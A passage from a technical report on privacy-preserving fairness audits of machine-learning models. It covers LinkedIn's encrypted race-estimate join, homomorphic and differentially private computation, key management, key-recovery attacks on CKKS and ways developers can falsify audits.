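Weighting people this way can understate a real gap. Suppose a model approves 50% of group A and 30% of group B, whatever their surnames and postcodes. Half the applicants are 80% likely to be in A, and the other half are 20% likely. The model approves 46% of the first half (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 30%) and 34% of the second. The weighted rates are 43.6% for A and 36.4% for B, so a 20-point gap appears as 7.2 points. The estimate would be correct if approval depended only on surname and postcode, but an auditor usually cannot tell whether it does. Osoba and colleagues list this underestimation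 among the system's limits and note that their confidence intervals leave out any error in the race estimates.

A check against the survey answers showed that adding first names made no meaningful difference to the estimates, and that dropping location made them worse for smaller groups. The check covers only members who chose to answer the survey, and they differ from the rest. In one trial calculation, the system estimated that 23.3% of White members and 21.9% of Black members held senior roles. A separate analysis of survey respondents found 34.6% and 33.4%.

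The calculation also uses the survey answers, after the Responsible AI team randomly changes about 5% of them. The team then slightly lowers any probability above 82.5%, so that a survey answer does not stand out among the estimates. Members can opt out of having their data used.

### How LinkedIn's two teams combine their data

LinkedIn's private join relies on commutative encryption, in which two layers of encryption give the same result in either order. For example, suppose a member's identifier is 5. The Responsible AI team encrypts by cubing a number and the product team by raising it to the seventh power, and both keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. The identifier becomes 10 and then 14 if the Responsible AI team encrypts first, or 17 and then 14 if the product team does. The teams can therefore compare the final values without knowing each other's secret powers. LinkedIn's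 version works on an elliptic curve with much larger numbers.

The product team acts as the developer. The protocol runs as follows, with keys that each team generates for that session alone.

1. The Responsible AI team encrypts its member identifiers with its own layer and the race probabilities with a separate key that only it holds. It sends both to the product team and deletes the readable table.
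2. The product team adds its layer to the identifiers, shuffles the rows and returns them.
3. The product team encrypts its own identifiers with its layer and the outcomes with the Paillier scheme, then sends both.
4. The Responsible AI team adds its layer to these identifiers, matches the two tables and deletes the identifiers.
5. It decrypts the race probabilities, multiplies each encrypted outcome by them and adds up the results for each group.
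6. The product team decrypts the totals and divides.

The protocol uses Paillier encryption, which is additively rather than fully homomorphic, and never multiplies two ciphertexts. Badrinarayanan and colleagues ruled out applying FHE to the whole data set because of its performance at LinkedIn's scale.

Paillier works only on whole numbers from zero up to a fixed limit, so the teams scale fractions up by a power of ten and round them. They store negative numbers at the top of the range. If the range ran from 0 to 999, −3 would become 997, and adding 5 would give 1,002, which wraps around to 2. They leave the middle third of the range empty, so a total that lands there signals an overflow.

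Osoba and colleagues state that neither team can link a row of the matched table to a member. For the Responsible AI team, this depends partly on employees not trying to. Each row's six race probabilities are estimated from a surname and a postcode, and precise values may match very few combinations of the two. An employee who recalculated the estimates could work out who some of the rows belong to, and so learn that those members were in the product team's data, though the outcomes would remain encrypted.

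### What the random mask hides

Before the product team decrypts the totals, the Responsible AI team multiplies the numerator and denominator of each ratio by the same random whole number, *q*. The factor cancels when the product team divides. According to Osoba and colleagues, the product team learns the ratio but not its numerator or denominator.

However, the product team can often recover both parts. Suppose the totals are 151 and 200, and *q* is 7,919. The product team decrypts 1,195,769 and 1,583,800. Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, returns 7,919 after four divisions. Dividing the decrypted numbers by 7,919 gives 151 and 200.

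This recovers the ratio in its lowest terms. If the totals were 150 and 200, the greatest common divisor would be 50*q*, and the product team would get 3 and 4. It could not tell 150 out of 200 from 300 out of 400. But about 61% of pairs of large whole numbers have no common factor above 1, and most of the others share only a small one, so a team that knows roughly how large the group is can usually work out the actual totals. The same method works on LinkedIn's real totals, which are sums of scaled-up probabilities. A larger *q* would not prevent this, because an exact ratio determines its lowest terms. For example, 0.755 is 151/200.

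The product team therefore learns each group's total outcome and approximate size in its data. It does not learn any individual's race probabilities or survey answer from this alone, and it already knew the outcomes. xD's protocol gives the model's owner the same two numbers openly. The leak matters more if the product team is dishonest, because the trick with fake outcomes described earlier is easiest with the exact totals.

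The protocol also allows for results that only the Responsible AI team should learn. That team masks the totals before the product team decrypts them, then removes the mask when the product team sends them back. If the mask is a different random number added to each total, the product team has no common factor to find. The Responsible AI team could then report rounded rates.

### Confidence intervals from 1,000 resamples

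LinkedIn estimates uncertainty by bootstrap resampling. The Responsible AI team draws rows at random from the matched table, putting each one back before the next draw, until the sample is as large as the original. It does this 1,000 times and computes the encrypted totals for each sample. The product team decrypts the totals and divides them to get 1,000 rates for each group. The range of the middle 95% of these rates is the group's confidence interval. Additive encryption is enough because a row drawn twice is just added to the totals twice.

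Osoba and colleagues chose this method because the usual formulas involve squares, and Paillier cannot square a ciphertext. But the product team can square its outcomes before encrypting them, just as it makes its comparisons beforehand. For a group whose weighted average is $\mu_j$, with race probabilities $p_{ij}$, a standard approximation is

$$\text{se}(\mu_j)^2 \approx \frac{\sum_i p_{ij}^2 v_i^2 - 2\mu_j \sum_i p_{ij}^2 v_i + \mu_j^2 \sum_i p_{ij}^2}{\left(\sum_i p_{ij}\right)^2}$$

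The Responsible AI team can read the probabilities, so it could replace the 1,000 resamples with two more encrypted sums per group. But resampling requires fewer assumptions, which is useful for small groups, and the team can run the resamples in parallel.

LinkedIn reports evidence of a disparity only if the groups' confidence intervals don't overlap. This rule can miss real differences. In the earlier example, suppose the model had been right about 160 of the 200 people instead of 150. The intervals would overlap, running from 84.9% to 89.1% for the larger group and from 74.5% to 85.5% for the smaller one. But the interval for the gap would run from 1.1 to 12.9 points, which excludes zero. The product team could avoid the problem by subtracting one group's rate from the other's within each resample.

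### What LinkedIn tested and found

One of LinkedIn's measures, the listwise outcome test, compares candidates in neighbouring positions of a ranking by subtracting the lower candidate's relevance, as observed afterwards, from the higher candidate's. If the result is negative on average when members of one group rank just above members of another, the system may be favouring the first group without justification. The test weights each pair by the probability that the higher candidate belongs to the first group multiplied by the probability that the lower one belongs to the second. This assumes that neighbours' races are unrelated, which may be wrong if the model places similar people together.

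Osoba and colleagues tested this measure on 40,000 artificial searches with known answers. The encrypted results were within 0.0003 of the correct values in all nine comparisons they report. For example, a true difference of 0.3400 came out as 0.3397. This is good evidence that the arithmetic works, including for negative numbers. But the researchers made race unrelated to the outcomes, so the correct answer was the same for every pair of groups. The test would therefore have missed a programming error that swapped two groups' columns.

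They then measured two production systems.

The first system ranks members. To get enough neighbouring pairs for the test, the auditors merged the racial categories into two groups, one for historically marginalised members (Black, Hispanic and Native American) and one for everyone else. They found no significant evidence that either group was ranked too high or too low in the top six positions. Merging gives the test more power, but if the system favoured one marginalised group and disadvantaged another, the two effects could cancel out.

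For the second system, which recommends jobs, LinkedIn compared the quality of the recommendations that members of six racial groups received, using a standard score for how close a list comes to the ideal order. All six confidence intervals overlapped, so LinkedIn classed the bias as low. But every group's average was below 80% of the average for the full test data. The six groups include everyone in the measurement, so the members measured must have received worse recommendations than the rest. Osoba and colleagues think this is most likely because the measurement leaves out members outside the US and those in some US states with stricter privacy laws. The comparison between groups may still be sound for the members it includes but may not hold for the others.

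They do not report how wide the intervals were for either system, so readers cannot tell how large a gap the measurements could have missed. Outside the US, a similar system would need comparable census tables and an agreed set of ethnic categories, which the EU lacks. In the US, federal agencies must add a Middle Eastern or North African category by March 2029, while LinkedIn's tables date from 2010.

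### What FHE adds

In the shared-key arrangement, the computing party can read neither the groups nor the outcomes. It has to multiply the two while both are encrypted, so encryption that supports only addition is not enough. CKKS supports this multiplication, as well as later steps such as division, before anyone decrypts the result.

CKKS has no division operation, so programs build one from multiplication and subtraction. Choi (2025), in *PP-STAT*, starts with a polynomial that gives a rough value for $1/\sqrt{x}$, then improves it with Newton's method:

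$$y_{\text{new}} = 0.5\,y\,(3 - x y^2)$$

For $x = 4$, the correct answer is 0.5. Starting from a guess of 0.4, successive steps give 0.472, 0.498 and 0.49998. Squaring the result gives $1/x$, and multiplying by $1/x$ is the same as dividing by $x$. Choi's program does six of these steps and two ciphertext refreshes, which took 95 seconds on one processor thread. The average error was about 0.005% for values between 0.001 and 100. The range has to be fixed in advance, so an auditor must know roughly how small the smallest group could be.

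The same function gives standard deviations and correlations under encryption. On the 48,842 records of the Adult data set, Choi computed the correlation between age and weekly working hours in 222 seconds. The result, 0.0716, had a relative error of 0.014%.

Ranking takes more work because it requires comparisons. An auditor might need it to find each group's median interest rate when nobody involved can read all the rates. *Efficient Ranking, Order Statistics, and Sorting under CKKS* (Mazzone, Everts and colleagues, 2024) copies the list into a grid so that one approximate comparison covers every pair of values at once. A value's rank is the number of smaller values plus an allowance for ties. The method ranked 128 values in 5.76 seconds, found the largest or smallest in 12.83 seconds and sorted them all in 78.64 seconds. The grid needs a cell for every pair, or 16,384 cells for 128 values,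 so the work grows quickly with the length of the list. Very close values can also end up in the wrong order.

Most audits don't need encrypted division, because the parties can decrypt two totals and divide them. FHE is more useful when even the totals should stay hidden. Suppose the parties want to learn only whether women's approval rate is at least 80% of men's. If the lender approves $K_w$ of $N_w$ women and $K_m$ of $N_m$ men, the condition is

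$$K_w N_m \ge 0.8\, K_m N_w$$

Suppose women's approval rate must be at least 80% of men's, and a lender approves 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men. The test compares 30 × 100 = 3,000 with 0.8 × 50 × 100 = 4,000, and the lender fails because the first number is smaller. The encrypted calculation needs a few multiplications and one approximate comparison, but no division.

### When totals reveal one person

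Even if the encryption works perfectly, the published results can reveal information about individuals. Suppose one audit finds that a model was right about 150 of 200 people in a group, and a second audit of the same people plus one more finds that it was right about 151 of 201. Comparing the results shows that the model was right about the added person. Publishing only the accuracy rates would reveal this too, because accuracy rises from 75% to 75.1% if the added prediction was right and falls to 74.6% if it was wrong.

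The developer usually knows each person's outcome already and wants to learn their group. In xD's protocol, a dishonest agency could submit a list with one person on it. If the count for a group comes back as 1, the agency learns that the person belongs to that group. *Enabling Third-Party Audits of Algorithmic Systems with Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (Walton and Lazovich, 2024) lists exact results as an advantage of private joins and privacy attacks as a disadvantage.

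A developer can also recover everyone's group membership at once using models that look ordinary. Hamman and colleagues took 100 people from the Adult data set, about a tenth of them Black, and made 40 versions of one model by adding small random changes to its predictions. The versions averaged about 86% accuracy, and their demographic parity gaps were enough to recover the race of all 100 people. With 1,000 people, 400 versions were enough. Each gap gives one equation about who belongs to which group. Solving for 100 unknowns normally takes about 100 equations, but fewer are enough when one group is small.

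A minimum group size is the simplest defence. It must apply to the number of people who match, because a dishonest agency could pad its list with invented identifiers. It stops audits of a single person but not the subtraction attack, since groups of 200 and 201 both pass. It also fails when everyone in a group has the same result. For example, if a model refused all 50 members, the total reveals all 50 decisions. A compliance team can block the simplest subtractions by using the same people in every audit, but Hamman and colleagues' attack works even on a fixed set of people.

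Differential privacy limits what subtraction can reveal by adding random noise to the answer. Changing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$, which is about 2.7 when the parameter ε is 1. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy.

The amount of noise depends on how much one person could change the answer. In the simplest method, the compliance team sets the noise for the worst possible data, in which a group has only one or two members and one person can change the gap by about 50 points. For the earlier groups of 1,000 and 200, with ε set at 1, half of the answers would be more than 35 points from the truth, which is too inaccurate to measure a 12-point gap. Hamman and colleagues' method adjusts the noise to the actual group sizes. Half of its answers would be within 3.6 points of the truth, but one in ten would be off by more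 than 23 points because the method uses a type of noise with frequent extreme values.

A compliance team can do better in this example by adding noise to the counts instead of the gap. The developer knows how many predictions were right overall, so to compute the gap it needs only the size of the smaller group and the number of its members the model got right. Changing one person's group alters each count by at most 1. With ε at 1, the noise would typically move the gap by about 2 points, less than the 3.2-point standard error from sampling. The compliance team can add this noise to the encrypted totals before the developer decrypts them, which requires only additively homomorphic encryption. If LinkedIn did this, the product team could still remove the mask but would see only noisy totals.

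LinkedIn adds its noise earlier, to the survey answers, with ε set to 4.5. This lets a result's probability change by a factor of up to about 90, and Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee would be weak by itself. They also rely on quick data deletion, minimum population sizes and legal approval.

Each further audit adds to the total ε. Ten audits at ε = 1 give the same guarantee as one at ε = 10, which allows the probability of a result to differ by a factor of up to about 22,000. In Hamman and colleagues' experiment with 40 models, the reported gaps were off by an average of 7.8 points at a total ε of 5. The average error fell below 0.1 points at ε = 100, but the formal guarantee then offers almost no protection. A compliance team therefore has to decide in advance how many audits it will answer.

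## Creating, holding and destroying the keys

Noise and query limits control what people can learn from an audit's answers, but only if the right party holds the secret key. Whoever holds that key can decrypt every ciphertext made with the matching public key, including individual records that the audit would release only as totals.

In encrypted training, the developer has the whole customer database in encrypted form, including race, sex and age, and needs only the key to read it. If the compliance team keeps the key in a company key store that the developer's engineers administer, one of them can copy it and read everything. The protocol would run as before, so the compliance team might never find out. A key in a backup or a crash report carries the same risk. If those engineers also administer the customer database, they can read race there without the key, so the encryption does not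 protect it from them.

### From key generation to deletion

An audit with one key holder could handle its keys in this order:

1. The two teams agree on the computation, the outputs that the key holder may decrypt and who may see each one. They settle this first because the encryption settings depend on the computation.
2. The key holder generates the keys on a machine that the other team's staff and administrators cannot reach.
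3. It sends the public key to anyone who will encrypt data and the evaluation key to whoever will compute. Neither key is secret, but the recipients must check that both are genuine. A developer who swapped in a public key of its own could read whatever the other side encrypted with it.
4. The key holder decrypts only the agreed outputs and logs each decryption.
5. It adds noise to an output, if the scheme requires this, before anyone else sees it.
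6. It destroys the secret key and every backup of it, and the computing party deletes the ciphertexts.

The fourth step is hard to enforce because a ciphertext does not reveal its contents. A developer could return the encrypted race column and label it a model. This is harmless if the compliance team, which is allowed to read the column, keeps the result to itself, but not if the team forwards decrypted results without looking at them.

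The algorithms from de Castro and colleagues do not include a step for destroying the keys. The compliance team has little reason to keep the secret key after decrypting the last model, because it still has the original records in readable form.

Deleting the ciphertexts matters even after the key is destroyed, because anyone who kept them could still read the records if they later found a copy of the key or a way to calculate it.

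### Three ways to hold the secret key

| Regime | Who can decrypt | What a thief gains from one party's key | What happens if a party refuses to decrypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single holder (de Castro and colleagues) | Compliance team | Every record and model encrypted under that key | The developer is left with ciphertexts it cannot read |
| Session keys (Osoba and colleagues) | Each team, for the data it encrypted; the product team also decrypts the totals | That team's data from one session | The session ends without a result |
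| Shared key | Only enough parties acting together | Nothing, if the thief has too few parts | Nobody can decrypt if too few parties remain |

Giving the key to a single holder is the simplest arrangement, and it suits a compliance team that is allowed to read all the data. But one leak exposes everything encrypted under the key, so a team that reuses a key for several audits puts all of them at risk.

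LinkedIn limits that damage by using new keys for each session. As Osoba and colleagues describe it, each team's computing job holds its keys only in working memory and destroys them by the end of the session. The Responsible AI team deletes the key to the race probabilities sooner, once it has computed the encrypted totals. The teams exchange encrypted files through a shared file system but never store the keys there. Someone who later breaks into one team's storage therefore finds no keys from earlier sessions.

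These rules do not protect a running session from someone who controls the machines. An administrator who could read the memory of both teams' jobs would have both sets of keys. Destroying the keys also makes old results harder to check. If someone disputes a measurement a year later, nobody can decrypt the stored totals again, so the teams would have to rerun the test on whatever data they still hold.

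LinkedIn sensibly never creates a key for decrypting member identifiers, since the join only needs to compare them. During the session, however, anyone with both teams' encryption keys could still recover identifiers by encrypting every known member identifier and looking for matches.

### A joint decryption, step by step

With a shared key, each party holds a part of the secret key and nobody ever assembles the whole. To see how this works, it helps to look inside a ciphertext. A CKKS ciphertext has two components, a random value $a$ and a second value

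$$b = a \times s + m + e$$

where $s$ is the secret key, $m$ the message and $e$ the noise. In a real scheme these are lists of thousands of numbers. In this toy version they are single numbers, and everyone keeps only the remainder after dividing by 1,009.

Suppose the secret key is 7, the message is 200 and the noise is 3. If $a$ is 45, then $b$ is 45 × 7 + 200 + 3 = 518. A single key holder would decrypt by computing 518 − 45 × 7 = 203, which is close enough to 200.

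Now suppose that the compliance team holds 300 and the developer holds 716. These add up to 1,016, which leaves 7. Each team chose its own number at random, and neither knows the other's or the total. They decrypt as follows:

1. Both teams check that the ciphertext (45, 518) is the output they agreed to open.
2. The compliance team multiplies 45 by 300, which leaves 383. It adds a small random number, say 2, and sends 385.
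3. The developer multiplies 45 by 716, which leaves 941. It adds its own random number, say −1, and sends 940.
4. Whoever combines the results subtracts both from 518 and gets 202.

The random numbers protect the two parts of the key. If the compliance team had sent 383, the developer could have looked for the number that leaves 383 when multiplied by 45 and found that only 300 does. In a real system the random numbers must be much larger than the noise already in the ciphertext.

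The party that combines the results sees the answer first. *A Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption Approach to Confidential Federated Kaplan–Meier Survival Analysis* (Veeraragavan, Boudko and Nygård, 2024) uses a shared CKKS key to estimate patients' survival from many hospitals' data. If the committee that holds the key also combines the results, the coordinator sees only ciphertexts. If the coordinator combines them, it may briefly see the decrypted totals. In an audit, a developer that combined the results could see an unfavourable result and claim that decryption had failed.

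**If either party refuses** to use its half of the key, the other cannot decrypt anything. A developer that expects to fail the audit has a reason to refuse or to "lose" its half, so the contract could count a refusal as a failed audit. The parties could instead split the key into three parts, any two of which are enough to decrypt, and give the third to an outside auditor. The developer could no longer block the result, but the compliance team and the auditor could also decrypt the developer's model without its consent.

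**Two colluding parties** can read everything encrypted under the key if two parts of it are enough to decrypt. Requiring more parts protects against collusion but gives more parties the power to block the audit. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier systems for training a model on many clients' data. In one, all the clients shared one secret key, so the server could read everything by colluding with any of them. In the other, every client had to take part in each decryption, but the protection still failed if all but one colluded.

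Splitting the key does not stop a party from subtracting what it already knows from a decrypted total. Veeraragavan and colleagues simulated hospitals that shared exact totals, and each hospital could subtract its own counts to recover the exact combined counts of the others. With only two hospitals, this revealed one hospital's counts to the other. Their system therefore publishes only the survival curve. A two-party audit has the same problem if both parties contribute to a total, so they should agree to decrypt something less revealing, such as whether the gap is below 5 percentage points.

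Joint decryption need not reduce accuracy much. With 60,000 synthetic patients spread over up to 500 sites, the encrypted survival curves matched those from pooled, unencrypted data, with errors of roughly one in 100 million. In *Towards Privacy-preserving and Fairness-aware Federated Learning Framework*, Bendoukha, Demirag and colleagues use a shared CKKS key to combine models without revealing how fair each client's model is. They report that encryption added only 5% to the computation.

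### How an exact answer reveals the key

The calculation that would expose one party's part of a shared key can also expose a key held by a single party, as Li and Micciancio showed in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* (2021). Their attacker follows the protocol and sees a CKKS ciphertext and the exact result of decrypting it.

In the toy example, a developer has the ciphertext (45, 518), and the compliance team tells it that the decrypted value is 203. The developer subtracts 203 from 518 to get 315, then finds the number that gives 315 when multiplied by 45. That number, 7, is the secret key.

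The attack works because 203 includes the noise. If the developer knew only the true message, 200, it would look for a number that leaves 318 and get 747 instead of the key, 7. Anyone could guess a key that small, but a real key has thousands of unknown numbers, and a small error in each equation makes the system extremely hard to solve. Cryptographers call this problem learning with errors. CKKS relies on a more structured form of it, Ring-LWE. An exact decryption supplies the missing errors and leaves ordinary linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly.

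Encrypted training can create these conditions after the audit is over. The developer computed the final model, so it has the ciphertext. The compliance team decrypts the model, approves it and returns it for deployment. If the team returns the exact decrypted values, the developer can calculate the secret key and decrypt the customer records it received in the first round, without breaking any rule of the protocol. Semantic security does not rule this out, because its definition assumes an adversary who never sees a decrypted result. Li and Micciancio proposed a stricter definition, IND-CPA-D, in which the adversary does see decrypted results.

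The protocol that de Castro and colleagues describe avoids the attack because it gives the model only to the compliance team and sends the developer a signal to stop. The compliance team can also safely refresh ciphertexts, since it returns a new ciphertext to the developer, not a readable value, so the risk comes from what a lender does next.

A team that hands over only part of the decrypted list reveals less. A model with 20 coefficients might fill 20 of 16,384 slots, and the simplest form of the attack needs all 16,384. But sharing only part of the list doesn't guarantee safety, especially if the team releases several results under the same key.

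A malicious developer can get the secret key more easily by making up a ciphertext in which $a$ is −1 and $b$ is 0, and returning it as the trained model. Decrypting it gives 0 + 1 × 7 = 7, so the "model" that the compliance team sends back is the secret key. Adding a little noise would not help, because the developer could set $a$ to −100 instead and get roughly 700.

For regression models, a compliance team can avoid both attacks by refitting the accepted model on its unencrypted data and handing over the new coefficients. These were never encrypted, so they contain no encryption noise and reveal nothing about the key. But a team that can easily do this has little need for encrypted training.

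### Adding noise before release

If the compliance team has to release a decrypted result, it can protect the key by first adding random noise to the result, which hides the noise from the encryption. This added noise is separate from the noise that a developer adds for circuit privacy, which protects the model's weights.

Li, Micciancio and colleagues (2022), in *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy*, proved that adding normally distributed noise is enough and that much less noise would not be. As a rule of thumb, every two bits of protection reduces precision by one bit. For 30 bits of protection, which leaves an attacker roughly a one-in-a-billion chance of learning something useful, the added noise must be at least 33,000 times the largest error from the encrypted computation, which removes about five decimal places of precision.

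A regression model can usually tolerate this loss of precision. If encrypted training gives coefficients accurate to ten decimal places, the released coefficients are accurate to about five. In the experiment on the Adult data set, the marital-status coefficients had standard errors of about 0.03, so sampling error was thousands of times larger than the added noise would be. The compliance team can also run its fairness tests on the exact coefficients and add noise only to the copy it releases.

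Adding noise is a bigger problem when the computation leaves few accurate digits, because the team then needs more precise encryption settings, which slow every operation. The noise must also grow with the square root of the number of releases, so making 100 releases under one key loses another decimal place of accuracy. If the developer asks for the same model twice, the team should send the same noisy copy, because fresh noise each time would let the developer average it out.

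Rounding is a weaker remedy. It usually removes the encryption noise, but when a value is close to a rounding boundary, the noise determines whether it rounds up or down. Group approval rates similarly reveal little, because the noise affects them only if someone's score is almost exactly at the cut-off.

Bendoukha and colleagues argue that CKKS's own noise gives the people in the training data differential privacy without adding more. This claim concerns only what the output reveals about those people, so fresh noise is still needed to protect the key from someone who has both the ciphertext and the exact output.

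### Failed defences and exact schemes

The noise has to be set from the worst error that the computation could produce. Guo, Nabokov and colleagues (2024), in *Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures*, recovered the secret key from a single released result when OpenFHE, a widely used open-source library, set the noise from an estimate of the average error. Such an estimate can be far too low if, for example, the computation adds a ciphertext to itself many times, because the errors then add up instead of partly cancelling.

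Schemes for exact arithmetic, such as BFV, BGV and TFHE, seemed immune at first because decryption rounds the noise away. But if the noise grows too large, decryption gives a wrong answer, which reveals something about the noise. Checri, Sirdey and colleagues (2024) turned this into an attack in *On the Practical CPAD Security of "exact" and Threshold FHE Schemes and Libraries*. The attack typically took less than an hour on a laptop and needed a few thousand ciphertexts and up to about a million decryptions. An audit that decrypts four models a round would perform far fewer decryptions, but a service that scored applicants and answered queries all year might reach a million. They also found that shared-key versions of CKKS, BFV and BGV would be insecure if the parties left out the random numbers in their partial decryptions.

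The remedy for exact schemes is to choose settings that make a wrong answer almost impossible. TFHE-rs, an open-source library for TFHE, has adopted default settings with a failure probability of at most $2^{-128}$. LinkedIn's Paillier encryption has no noise in its answers and no decryption failures, so these attacks do not apply to it.

The documentation for Microsoft SEAL, another library, advises users to treat decrypted results as private to the owner of the secret key and, if they must share any, to share as few bits as possible. OpenFHE has a mode that runs the computation twice, first to measure the noise and then to produce a result with enough extra noise to hide it. Because of Guo and colleagues' attack, an auditor should use this mode only if the first run performs the same computation as the second and includes the most extreme data the second could process.

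### Standard parameters

The strength of a CKKS key depends mainly on two settings, the ring degree and the modulus. The ring degree is the number of unknown values in the secret key, and the number of slots is half the ring degree. The modulus is the number at which the arithmetic wraps around, like 1,009 in the toy example. A larger modulus leaves room for more multiplications but makes the key easier to find, so it requires a larger ring degree, which slows everything down.

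The usual target is 128-bit security, meaning that the best known attack takes about $2^{128}$ operations. The *Homomorphic Encryption Standard* (2018), by a group of researchers from universities, companies and government, gives the largest safe modulus for each ring degree. These are its limits for the most common type of key, against attackers without a quantum computer:

| Ring degree | Slots | Largest modulus at 128-bit security | Largest modulus at 256-bit security |
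|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 4,096 | 218 bits | 118 bits |
| 16,384 | 8,192 | 438 bits | 237 bits |
| 32,768 | 16,384 | 881 bits | 476 bits |

*Security Guidelines for Implementing Homomorphic Encryption* (Bossuat, Cammarota and colleagues, 2024) updated the tables, lowering the 128-bit limits by one or two per cent and adding larger rings.

A common layout sets aside 120 bits of the modulus and uses 40 for each level. Scoring applicants with a logistic regression takes one level, or 160 bits in total, which fits in the smallest ring in the table. Adding the polynomial for the sigmoid raises this to three levels, or 240 bits, which does not fit. A compliance team that applies its cut-off to the decrypted scores can skip the sigmoid and use a ring half the size.

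For LinkedIn's system, Osoba and colleagues list a 2,048-bit Paillier modulus among standard choices for 128-bit security. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2020) rates encryption that depends on the difficulty of factoring a 2,048-bit number at only 112 bits, and requires a 3,072-bit number for 128-bit security. The system is therefore weaker than described, although breaking 112-bit security is still far beyond any known attacker.

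### The lattice attack of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a new attack on Ring-LWE that AI had found. Cryptographers classify Ring-LWE as a lattice problem because an attacker can restate it as a search for short vectors in a regular grid of points. The attack needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has. Three independent researchers confirmed the attack, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026).

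Public discussion of the attack focused mainly on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards for encryption and signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), some of whose members saw the results two weeks early, judged the attack hopelessly impractical against both. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), CIRG estimates that attacking the smallest versions would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises users of these standards to do nothing for now, since rushing to change keys could cause more harm than the attack.

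Neither assessment estimates how much computation an attack on homomorphic encryption would take, and some of their reassurance does not apply to it. The attack's running time is about $n^{O(\log n)}$ for a fixed rank, where $n$ is the ring degree and the rank is the number of ring components in the key. This grows much more slowly with $n$ than cryptographers expected. ML-KEM keeps $n$ at 256 and increases security by raising the rank, which steeply increases the computation the attack needs. CKKS normally has a rank of 1 and increases security by raising $n$, and the attack improves most on earlier ones as $n$ grows.

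If the logarithm of the computation the attack needs grows with the square of $\log n$, doubling the ring from 32,768 to 65,536 raises that logarithm by only about 14%. Against earlier attacks, the same step roughly doubles the security level if the modulus stays the same. Moving to a larger ring would therefore be a poor defence for CKKS if someone made the attack practical. But the formula leaves out constants that are evidently enormous, so it cannot show how close the attack is to being practical against CKKS.

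Before Anthropic released the paper, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that Ring-LWE can no longer count as hard for quantum computers, and warned that researchers often improve the constants in such attacks. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes Aaronson's later update, which says that the effect might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the computation that higher ranks require. That question matters for ML-KEM but does not make CKKS any safer, because CKKS already has the lowest possible rank. Earlier in 2026, fprox warned in *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* that another quantum result might affect FHE, but soon updated the title to answer "No!"

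Attacks that run on ordinary computers matter more for an audit today. Anthropic reported no improvement in such attacks against mainstream lattice schemes. CIRG mentions separate attacks of this kind, on structured lattices, that take slightly less than exponential time. They build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. CIRG gives no figures for the attacks' practical effect.

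None of this had changed the recommended parameters by the start of December 2026. NIST had made no statement by 1 December, according to Ryan, who expected an assessment to take weeks or months. The 2024 tables therefore remain the best available guide for CKKS. CIRG advises users of the NIST standards to choose the highest security level their application can support. For CKKS with a ring degree of 32,768, going from 128-bit to 256-bit security would reduce the levels in the layout above from 19 to 8.

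CIRG also recommends combining schemes that rely on different mathematics, but this would help little in an encrypted audit. A second layer of encryption would protect files from outsiders, but the developer would have to remove it before computing on them. Schemes built on unstructured lattices look safer after Anthropic's results, but CKKS needs the ring structure to pack thousands of numbers into one ciphertext.

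The most useful precaution is to make sure the developer deletes the ciphertexts. A person's race will be as sensitive in twenty years as it is today, and an attacker who breaks Ring-LWE can calculate the secret key from the public key, even if the compliance team has destroyed its own copy. LinkedIn's system encrypts outcomes with Paillier, which a large quantum computer could break using a method known since the 1990s. The race probabilities are safer because LinkedIn encrypts them with AES-256, a conventional cipher that no known quantum attack comes close to breaking.

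## Checking that the developer tested the model it uses

Good key management protects the records, but it doesn't show the compliance team how the developer produced its results. A developer asked to score 10,000 encrypted applicant records could ignore them, invent scores, and encrypt those instead. The invented scores would decrypt without error.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of risk to the 2015 Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the cars' software behaved differently in tests than on the road.

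### Ways to falsify an audit

The simplest way for a developer to cheat is to submit a different model from the one it uses. *Fairness Audit of Machine Learning Models with Confidential Computing* (Park, Kim and Lim, 2022) describes a developer that passes the test with a fair model and then deploys an unfair one. The tested and deployed models can also differ by accident if someone tests an old version.

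A developer can also run the right model and alter some of its answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) notes that this is easier when the developer sees every query before it has to answer any. Encrypting the test records makes it harder to alter answers for chosen people, because the developer cannot tell which records belong to women. But the developer can still add a bonus for features more common among women, which amounts to running a different model.

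In LinkedIn's arrangement, the product team supplies the outcomes, so it could alter them for members whose race it can guess. It also decrypts the totals and could misreport them. Paillier encryption makes it possible to detect misreporting, because the holder of the secret key can recover the random number inside a ciphertext as well as the total. If the product team hands over both, the Responsible AI team can encrypt the total again with that random number and check that it gets the same ciphertext, but it would then learn the totals too.

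Either the developer or the compliance team can supply unrepresentative data. A developer that supplies the test records can leave out those that make it look bad. Park and colleagues also consider data owners who falsify the group labels they contribute. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) studies a company that cheats through a colluding auditor. A compliance team inside a lender may want the lender to pass, so it could leave out data from a branch with a poor record.

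### An audit that hides which records count

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) propose a defence against altered answers in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*. They begin with a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches, and deleted the scam advertisements it found. The regulators saw a clean result, although Meta had not checked its advertisements in general.

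Their protocol keeps the developer from learning which records the compliance team will examine.

1. The two sides agree on a large candidate set of records, which both can read.
2. The developer runs its model on every candidate and stores the decisions in a table. It sends the compliance team a digest, a short code that commits the developer to the table without revealing its contents.
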